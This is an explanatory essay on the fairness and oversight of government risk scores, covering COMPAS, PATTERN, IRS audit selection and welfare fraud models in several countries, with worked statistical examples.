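Officials can follow a score too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject it too readily, which is called algorithm aversion. In real cases it is hard to tell either mistake from good judgment, because the official may know something that the researcher doesn't. To address this, researchers can run experiments with invented cases, in which everyone gets the same file and only the advice changes.

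Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. Participants in the second experiment also followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about the group of the person being judged, which the researchers call selective adherence. They did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

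The researchers recruited 1,345 civil servants for the third experiment. They again found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm, and this time participants did not follow stereotypical advice more readily either. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so the difference could also come from their training or from a wish to give the right answer in a study.

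The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so they can't rule out that people trust both too much. The participants also each judged a single invented file, with no backlog of cases and no effect on anyone. Earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time or the task is complex, and less when they have to answer for the decision. Caseworkers with a backlog of real claims might therefore behave quite differently from the participants.

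### Whether a human in the loop is a safeguard

Governments often respond to worries about scores by promising that a person will make or check the final decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy.

The best-known critique of human oversight, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the result, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence suggests otherwise, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty tools. When something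 goes wrong, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the result.

The bail research supports much of this argument, since most judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. The hotline staff did notice faulty scores, though, and one judge in ten improved on the formula. Whether officials can catch an error also depends on its type. Caseworkers can see that a file contains somebody else's conviction, or that a claimant's "undeclared partner" is her brother. But they can't tell from individual files that a model wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, because that shows up only across thousands of results.

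Like Wang and colleagues, Green would make an agency justify an algorithm before using it, but would also require evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. It would also be slow, and until its staff have used a tool, an agency can hardly prove that they will oversee it well. A limited pilot that recorded every override and its result would be a reasonable compromise, although selective labels would still hide some outcomes.

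Human review may be worth keeping even when officials rarely correct the score. The official may be the only person a claimant can talk to, and hearing a claimant's side has a value that error rates don't measure.

### What claimants and former prisoners want

Taxpayers in Dakar cared little whether an official or a formula valued their property, but people who depend on benefits may have more to lose. For a 2025 paper, *Heterogeneous Preferences and Asymmetric Insights for AI Use among Welfare Claimants and Non-Claimants*, Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked more than 3,000 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept AI that decided benefit claims faster but made more mistakes.

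The public as a whole would accept a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI. People who didn't claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when offered money for guessing correctly.

An agency that relies on general opinion polls can overlook opposition among claimants. Suppose 60% of non-claimants and 40% of claimants would accept a certain system, and claimants are a fifth of the population. A poll would show 56% in favour, although most claimants oppose the system. Survey respondents are also considering a hypothetical choice. Someone who has waited two months for a first payment might accept more errors than someone answering a survey, and someone who has lost a benefit by mistake might accept fewer.

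Former prisoners were even less likely to have been asked for their views. For *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) sent a paper questionnaire with ten open questions to men who had been through California's parole process. Thirty-one replied, 22 of them Hispanic, and they had served a median of 17 years. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in the state's prisons.

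The men mostly wanted help with the parole board. Several said that commissioners expected prisoners to sound uneducated, saw those who were articulate as manipulative, and saw those who fit the stereotype as unreformed. They suggested an app that would store certificates and sort them under the headings the board uses. One man hoped that software could also indicate when a prisoner had met the board's standards, and another said that commissioners who went against such an assessment would have to "clearly articulate why". New York's board already has to explain departures from a COMPAS rating, but these men wanted it to explain decisions that went against a record of how they had changed.

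They also asked for a forum for mock hearings and for plain explanations of terms such as "insight", which the board expects prisoners to show into their crimes. Some wanted material in Spanish so that their families could help find housing and write letters of support. Many had learned how hearings worked only from other prisoners, who read transcripts and compiled profiles of individual commissioners.

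The 31 answers show what some people want and why, but not how common those views are. Savage and colleagues found the men through referrals and organisations that help former prisoners, so the survey missed women, people still in prison and people without such contacts. It also recorded only the men's side of their hearings. Comparing transcripts would be one way to check whether commissioners treat educated Hispanic prisoners with more suspicion.

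The proposed app might also create new problems. If a parole board began to count certificates, prisoners in institutions with few courses would be at a disadvantage, and others might sign up for whichever courses earned the most credit.

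## Race in recidivism scores and tax audits

Researchers check whether a score treats racial groups differently by linking people's scores, or officials' decisions about them, to what happened later. They then compare groups, for instance on how often the score flagged Black and white people who did not reoffend. This can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in individual files.

Agencies often have no data on race, so researchers may have to infer it. They also have to rely on outcomes that police or auditors recorded, and those officials may watch some groups more closely than others. This can distort a comparison even if the score treats both groups alike. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 400 commit a new crime, and a score flags 60% of those 400 and 20% of everyone else. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other, whether or not the score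 flagged them. A researcher who can see only arrests would calculate these figures:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 360 | 360 |
| Flagged and arrested | 144 | 96 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 27% |
| Flagged but not arrested | 216 | 264 |
| All people not arrested | 760 | 840 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 28% | 31% |

The score seems harsher on the lightly policed group only because more of that group's offenders escaped arrest and were counted as false positives.

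Nobody has a full record of undetected crime, so *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) simulated it for 10,000 people from a database of criminal records. The gap in risk scores between Black and white people was much larger when the study matched them on their total number of crimes, including simulated ones, than when it matched them on arrests alone. Gaps between Hispanic and white people did not grow in the same way, but the database's labels for Hispanic ethnicity are guesses based on names. The results also depend on how realistic the simulated crimes are.

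### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and kept those the county had used in pretrial release decisions. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample of 400. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a flag.

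| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Low scorers who reoffended | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and three times as likely if only a high score counted as a flag.

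Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the scores meant the same for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

Both sides were right, because they were measuring different things. ProPublica measured the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend that the score had flagged, while Northpointe measured precision, which is the share of flagged people who reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with equal precision for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. If COMPAS had matched its precision and false negative rate for Black defendants to those for white defendants, its false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants, against 23% for white defendants.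 Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in recorded reoffending.

ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex who had similar records and charges and reoffended at similar rates. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the comparison left out questionnaire answers that COMPAS uses.

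*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data included too many reoffenders, because ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates barely change, because they are calculated only among people who did not reoffend. But if the error rates stay the same, the lower reoffending rate reduces the share of flagged defendants who reoffended from 61% to about 52%.

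Northpointe's claim was also only approximately true, because low-scoring Black defendants reoffended more often than low-scoring white defendants. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found no racial gap within risk groups at first, but one became detectable in the low-risk group after about nine months. The paper suggests that differences in housing, employment and social support may be responsible. Differences in policing could have the same effect. If arrests were a fair measure of crime, the gap would mean that COMPAS slightly understated the risk of low-scoring Black defendants.

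### Race and PATTERN

Federal law requires the Justice Department to check every year whether PATTERN, the federal prison tool, is racially neutral. As of January 2026, the latest review listed on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was the one that the National Institute of Justice published in August 2024. These are its findings for men, counting medium and high risk as flagged:

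| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested or returned to custody within three years | 43% | 50% | 42% | 28% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 12% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 37% | 25% |
| Precision | 72% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 83% |
| Difference in reoffending from white men with the same score, in percentage points | | −6.6 | −4.3 | −9.3 | +12.5 |

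PATTERN's false positive rates differ between Black and white men about as much as COMPAS's did in Broward County. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS would not work for PATTERN, because Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. PATTERN therefore overstates Black men's risk relative to white men's, even if arrests are a fair measure of reoffending. This gap has grown since earlier reviews, and for Black women it rose from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 points among those released in 2019.

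The errors go in both directions. PATTERN understates risk for Native American men and women relative to white people. Its separate score for violence understates risk for Black men, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be arrested for a violent offence than white men with the same score.

Criminal history and age affect a prisoner's PATTERN score far more than anything he does in prison. On the men's general scale, medium risk starts at 40 points. The longest criminal records add 40 points and being under 26 adds 35, while completing residential drug treatment takes off only four. In the review, 24% of Black men had the longest records, compared with 18% of white men, and 12% of Black men were over 50, compared with 29% of white men. These differences help explain why PATTERN rated 59% of Black men as medium or high risk, compared with 38% of white men. They don't explain why Black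 men reoffend less than white men with the same score.

The ratings affect how quickly prisoners earn time credits. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days for every 30 days of programmes, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and violence scales. Over two years of programmes, the difference is about 120 days. The men in the review left prison before these rules took effect in January 2020, so the figures show only how PATTERN would have rated them.

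The Justice Department has changed the cutoffs, which reduced the difference in ratings between racial groups. But changing cutoffs cannot make a given score correspond to the same risk for every group. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead of rearrest. This could remove some of the distortion, since a conviction requires more evidence than an arrest. Police would still influence who gets convicted, because they decide whom to arrest. In 2024 the reviewers did not know when the new data would be ready.

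### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues studied race in tax audits by combining nearly 72,000 random audits with records of about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits. Their main results are for 2014 tax returns.

The IRS does not record race, so researchers estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black. They used the filer's first name, surname and census block group, a small area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Suppose 12% of filers are Black, so the odds that a filer is Black are 0.12/0.88, or about 0.14. If a filer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common, and living in that block group four times as common, the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, to about 3.3, which is a probability of 77%.

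Multiplying the factors assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. But the main results barely changed when the researchers used neighbourhood alone. Their estimates also generally matched the race that about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers had given when registering to vote.

Probabilities cannot show exactly how many Black taxpayers the IRS audited, so Elzayn and colleagues calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to be too low and the other too high. In this invented example, the true numbers are known:

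| Probability of being Black | Black filers | Audits of Black filers | Other filers | Audits of other filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 200 | 4 |
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 800 | 8 |

The true audit rates are 28 in 1,000 for Black filers and 12 in 1,000 for others, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. A researcher sees only 28 audits in the first row and 12 in the second.

The low estimate divides each audit between Black and other filers according to the filer's probability of being Black. It assigns Black filers 80% of the 28 audits in the first row, which is 22.4, but the true number is 24. Over both rows, it gives audit rates of 2.48% for Black filers and 1.52% for others, a gap of 0.96 points. This gap is too small because, within each row, Black filers were audited at a higher rate than other filers with the same probability.

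The high estimate comes from fitting a straight line. The audit rate rises from 1.2% to 2.8% as the probability rises from 20% to 80%, so a rise from zero to 100% would add 1.6/0.6 = 2.67 percentage points. This is too large because it attributes the whole increase to race. Filers of the same race were also audited more often in the first row than in the second, perhaps because those in the first row had lower incomes.

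In general, let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audited a return, B whether the filer is Black, and b the estimated probability:

- Low estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- High estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Here E is an average, Var measures how much something varies, and Cov is positive when two things tend to rise together. The true gap lies between the estimates if both covariances are positive. In the North Carolina data, both were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). For people not claiming it, the evidence on the second covariance was inconclusive.

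By the low estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The high estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

### How the target created the gap

Elzayn and colleagues found that between 70% and 73% of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black EITC claimants more often than other EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, whose claimants are audited more than most people. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2023), Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits.

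Software selects most EITC returns for audit without using race, so individual prejudice is unlikely to be the cause of the gap in audit rates. Black claimants tended to underreport somewhat more, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported by similar amounts.

The researchers then tested different targets on the randomly audited returns of EITC claimants, where they knew the correct tax. They ranked the returns in four ways and selected the top 1.45% each time, to match the real audit rate.

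| How returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Known overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Known total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

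The rankings selected more Black claimants when the target was overclaimed credits and fewer when it was all underreported tax. The two predictive models were almost equally good at avoiding needless audits, since about 90% of the returns each selected had some underreporting.

Two hypothetical taxpayers show how this happens. One claims a niece who did not live with her for long enough and receives $3,000 too much in credits. The other is a contractor who hides most of his income, which gets him $2,000 in undue credits and saves him $15,000 in tax. A model that targets overclaimed credits ranks the aunt first, while one that targets total underreporting ranks the contractor first, because he has cost the government $17,000.

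By the low estimate, 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child as a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues did not study why, but they point to lower marriage rates and to rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support that child. Other claimants more often had very large amounts of hidden business income.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits and by how much, the gap among claimants would have been about 1.1 points, rather than almost 2. Errors in prediction may account for some of the difference. In the birth records that the IRS checks, the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), which advises the Treasury, reported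 that IRS researchers had made significant progress filling in missing data on parents.

The real selection formula is confidential, so the evidence that its target causes the gap is partly indirect. But the Dependent Database, which selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, was designed to find people who are not eligible for credits, according to government documents. The researchers' own model of overclaimed credits also produced a gap close to the real one. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the target affects the gap.

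### The cost of changing the target

An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the IRS targeted total underreporting, the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. By these figures, the average cost of an EITC audit would rise from about $33 to $345.

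If the number of audits stayed the same, the change would easily pay for itself, since audits chosen by the predictive models turned up about $4,200 more per return and cost only $312 more. But if the budget stayed the same, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits and would probably find less underreporting overall. Elzayn and colleagues also tested a compromise that changed the target but not the share of returns with substantial business income, and the racial gap was still smaller than under the actual selection.

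Cost is one common explanation for the focus on credits. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* also cites improper payments, which rose from 24% of EITC spending in 2020 to 32% in 2022. Many of these were honest mistakes. The focus is also partly political, because in 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in a deal with House Republicans to preserve funding for the credit. About two-thirds of EITC audits also take place before the IRS pays a refund, so it doesn't have to recover the money later.

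These are reasonable grounds for checking credits, but they do not require the IRS to value a dollar of overclaimed credit above a dollar of hidden income. Congress requires the agency to measure improper payments, which it can do with random audits, but not to give them priority when choosing ordinary audits.

### The IRS's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than expected from their share of the population. He said the IRS did not use race to select returns and was considering a broader audit target than overclaims of the earned income tax credit (EITC).

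That September the IRS announced that it would conduct substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and several other credits. In *Prepared Remarks*, Werfel (2023) also described an updated risk score, two trials of new selection methods and more action against dishonest tax preparers, who disproportionately serve low-income and minority taxpayers. He promised to publish the results of the trials.

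The IRS cut EITC audits sharply in fiscal year 2024. But its watchdog, TIGTA, found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the agency had no results yet from its efforts to reduce the racial gap and had not set measurable goals for doing so.

Without a goal, the IRS could call any cut in audits a success. If it halved EITC audits without changing how it chose them, audit rates would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

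## What disclosed welfare fraud models show

The researchers who measured the racial gap in tax audits had access to IRS records, but benefit agencies rarely allow such access. Most of what outsiders know about welfare fraud models comes from journalists, campaigners and supervisory bodies, who have each obtained different information.

### How outsiders get access

Information about these models usually comes from freedom of information requests, and the answer can depend on which office receives the request. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about its risk scores in October 2021, and the agency kept refusing for three years. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too. They then asked a supervisory body that had examined one of the agency's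 models in 2018, which gave them the data the agency had refused to release.

Some disclosures are accidental. When Rotterdam answered a request about its fraud model, it apparently left the training data inside the files it sent.

The threat of a lawsuit can also lead a government to disclose how its system works. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, worked for three years with disabled people in Manchester to challenge a scoring system at DWP, Britain's benefits department. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers got a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases and never saw the scores. The group concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the system was not causing unfair targeting of disabled people, and ended the case. Foxglove did not publish error rates for disabled and non-disabled claimants.

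Agencies occasionally disclose data voluntarily. Barcelona's public employment agency opened about 497,000 records from its job-matching service, which is unrelated to fraud. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found that men and women did equally well overall, but that in the middle salary range the service shortlisted women at only 79% of the rate for men. The software company kept its matching method secret even from the agency.

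What a reviewer can test depends on what the agency hands over:

| Material | What a reviewer can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Whether the agency uses facts such as language or family status | How much each fact counts |
| Code and fitted model | How a score changes when one fact changes | Whether the people flagged had done anything wrong |
| Training data | Whom the agency investigated in the past, and which groups were too small to learn from | How often the finished model is right |
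| Results for flagged and random cases | Error rates for each group | Which inputs cause the differences |

### Rotterdam and France: models without results

Rotterdam used machine learning from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Reporters published their analysis of the model in WIRED in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including recipients' age, sex, command of Dutch and length of last relationship, as well as caseworkers' impressions of them. The city trained it on 12,707 past investigations.

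Because the reporters could run the model, they could invent a claimant, change one fact and see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score. Experts who reviewed the model's performance told the reporters that it did little better than picking people at random.

A test of this kind proves that the model would treat two otherwise identical people differently. It can't show whether mothers or people with poor Dutch were overpaid more often, and Lighthouse Reports says it could not find out whether the people flagged in the Netherlands or France had committed fraud. But if a model predicts barely better than chance, an agency has little defence against the objection that the model singles out mothers. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after criticism from the city's watchdog.

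In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for scores that the family benefits agency, CNAF, used up to 2018. The agency would not release the current version. In the older versions, a person's score rose if they had a low income, were unemployed, received the minimum income benefit, lived in a poor neighbourhood or paid a high rent relative to their income.

CNAF defends the score as a way to find mistaken payments, not fraudsters, and says that mistakes are most common where a benefit depends on changing circumstances. This defence has some merit. A person who must report income every three months has four chances a year to get it wrong, while a family whose payment depends only on the number of children may have none. A score that predicts overpayments will therefore rank poor people highly even if they are as careful as anyone else. Campaigners, who have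 challenged the score in court, object that this makes poverty itself a ground for suspicion.

As with the IRS and its tax credits, the results depend heavily on the choice of target outcome. A score built to find overpayments does not send staff to look for underpayments. British claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), and claimants' own mistakes accounted for £3.7 billion of that.

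### Sweden: results without a model

The Swedish data cover a benefit for parents who miss work to look after a sick child. In 2017 the agency investigated 6,129 applicants for it, of whom 5,082 were chosen by the model and 1,047 at random. This disclosure is the most informative because the random cases give the base rate of mistakes in each group. The ratios below compare each group with its opposite, and a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

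| Group | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people with no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| People with a foreign background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| People without a degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| People below the median income | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

The result for women is the hardest to defend. The model flagged women more often than men and was right about them slightly less often. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, so different base rates can't explain the gap, whereas they could largely explain the one with COMPAS.

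The agency has a better answer for the other three groups, because its flags were right more often for them than for everyone else. Lighthouse Reports counters that these groups were still overrepresented compared with their share of the mistakes in the random sample. As in the COMPAS dispute, the two sides use different standards of fairness.

The 2017 data would have passed the agency's own fairness test for every group. A group fails the first step only if its share of flagged people is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample. The model could have cut their share of flagged people to just over 22%, flagging about three and a half women for every man, and the agency would not have looked further.

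Its estimate of fraud is also doubtful. Caseworkers checked a random sample for days that the agency had wrongly paid, without asking whether the parent meant to cheat. The agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent, while a four-day rule would have classed just over 6% that way. Of 1,054 cases whose outcome prosecutors reported in 2023, 249 ended in a conviction or plea bargain. That figure probably understates fraud because intent is difficult to prove, but it doesn't support the two-day rule.

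The agency did not dispute the analysis but defended its models as more accurate than random selection. It refused to release data for later years, so outsiders can't check whether the model kept treating women this way.

### Britain's Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, a loan to cover the wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the chance that a request is fraudulent, and an employee examines the high-risk requests before deciding whether to pay. Staff don't see the score, and DWP mixes in some randomly chosen low-risk requests, according to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. This design is sensible because it protects against automation bias and gives DWP some results for people the model did not flag.

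DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, compares groups by how often the model referred people and how often staff then refused to pay them. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused to pay.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referrals that staff refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times as likely | 1.21 times as likely |
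| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often than those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were correct far less often. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for some ages and promised to retrain it, but still found "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

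DWP considers it a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. This is a poor test, because couples pass it even though the model referred them nearly as often as single people and its referrals of couples were correct only a quarter as often. If staff refused half of the single people referred to them, they would refuse only 12% of the couples, and the other 88% would have been checked unnecessarily.

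The model's results for non-UK nationals fail DWP's test, but its precision for them was practically the same as for UK nationals, which is the standard that COMPAS's defenders favoured. However, a flag counts as correct whenever an employee refused the request. If staff are quicker to refuse foreigners, or foreigners find it harder to produce documents, the model's precision for them will be overstated.

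DWP did not test for differences by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. In evidence to MPs, Amnesty International argued that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Testing can still be possible when such data is missing, since American researchers estimated a racial gap in tax audits without any record of race.

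### The dispute over secrecy

The public first learned from DWP's 2021–22 accounts that the department was using machine learning against fraud, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The legal charity later obtained a fairness analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that officials had blacked out which ages and nationalities the model selected most often. Big Brother Watch's *Welfare Data Watch* says DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

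According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, a committee of MPs concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department published the fuller assessment in July 2025 and the transparency record that December. It withheld 17 fields from the record, including the model's name, the amount of training data and how often DWP uses the model.

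DWP again argued that fraudsters could exploit the details. That may justify hiding the model's inputs, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding error rates by group. Claimants who learn that the model over-refers people in their late fifties can't change their age. DWP also kept the model running after publishing the age figures it had once blacked out.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, closed its own inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown the IMA classified material and assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA decided that these citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage and took no further action.

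The public evidence is less conclusive. A model that leaves out nationality can still pick foreigners more often because it uses related facts, such as a short record in Britain. DWP's own figures show a 2.27-fold difference. Those figures cover all non-UK nationals together, so the IMA may have seen better ones for Europeans, but nobody else can check.

### What the model saves

In a letter to MPs in December 2025, DWP's most senior official disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through staff refusing about 7,000 requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is around 2,300 refusals a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP would not clarify whether the savings exceed the model's cost.

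Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. Deterrence is fair to count, but his figures can't show how much of it was due to the model. DWP estimated fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. The two ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen between those years.

DWP also claims that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a control group, which it says combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, and staff refuse a share *h* of the high-risk requests and *l* of the low-risk ones, they refuse (*h* + *l*)/2 of the control group. That is at least *h*/2, so the model could be at most twice as effective, which doesn't fit the claim. DWP may have meant that it sampled the same fraction of each kind, or it may have weighted the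 results. In either case, 2.9 would be a comparison with random selection.

Even then, the figure doesn't show how many flagged people are honest. DWP's upper estimate of fraud and error on advances is 7.5% of the money paid. If a similar share of requests involves fraud or error, a model 2.9 times as good as chance would be correct in at most 22% of its flags, and nearly four in five of the people it flagged would be entitled to their advance. This is a rough calculation, which DWP could replace by publishing the model's precision.

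### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the failures of other cities when it designed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project. The city later gave access to the model and its results to journalists, who published their account in MIT Technology Review in 2025.

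Early tests found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight each past case had in training. When the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems, and the city ended the project.

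Opponents see this as proof that the idea itself is wrong, because a city with good intentions, money and expert advice still could not make it work. Supporters of careful testing reply that the process succeeded, because a small pilot exposed the fault before the city used the model on everyone. They can add that caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate, and may be biased too.

The reversal may also be partly due to chance. Suppose a pilot wrongly flags 80 of 800 honest women (10%) and 64 of 800 honest men (8%). A gap of this size would appear fairly often even if the model treated both groups alike. A small pilot can detect large biases but is poor at confirming that small ones are gone. The stronger reason for stopping was that the model did not outperform the caseworkers, so it offered no benefit to justify even a modest risk of unfairness.

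### The agencies' reply

Agencies usually give two answers to these criticisms. One is that a human makes the decision. Sweden's agency argued that people the model wrongly selects suffer no disadvantage, because an investigator has the final word. But the model selects who gets investigated, and an investigation is a burden even for someone who is cleared. The agency would not explain why it had an equal-treatment procedure if being investigated did no harm.

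The burden varies a lot. In Britain, half of the claimants whom the model flagged and staff approved got their advance within a day of asking, while unflagged claimants typically got theirs the same day. Most people could bear a delay that short, but DWP doesn't report the longest waits, and people ask for an advance because they have run out of money.

The other reply is that random checks would trouble more honest people. We can test this with the British figures. Suppose 5% of requests are fraudulent and a fifth come from non-UK nationals. Suppose also that the model is 2.9 times as good as chance at finding fraud, refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, and is equally precise for both groups.

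| Checks | Frauds found | Honest people checked | Honest non-UK nationals checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 100 | 1,900 | 380 |
| 690 chosen by the model | 100 | 590 | about 210 |
| 2,000 chosen by the model | 290 | 1,710 | about 620 |

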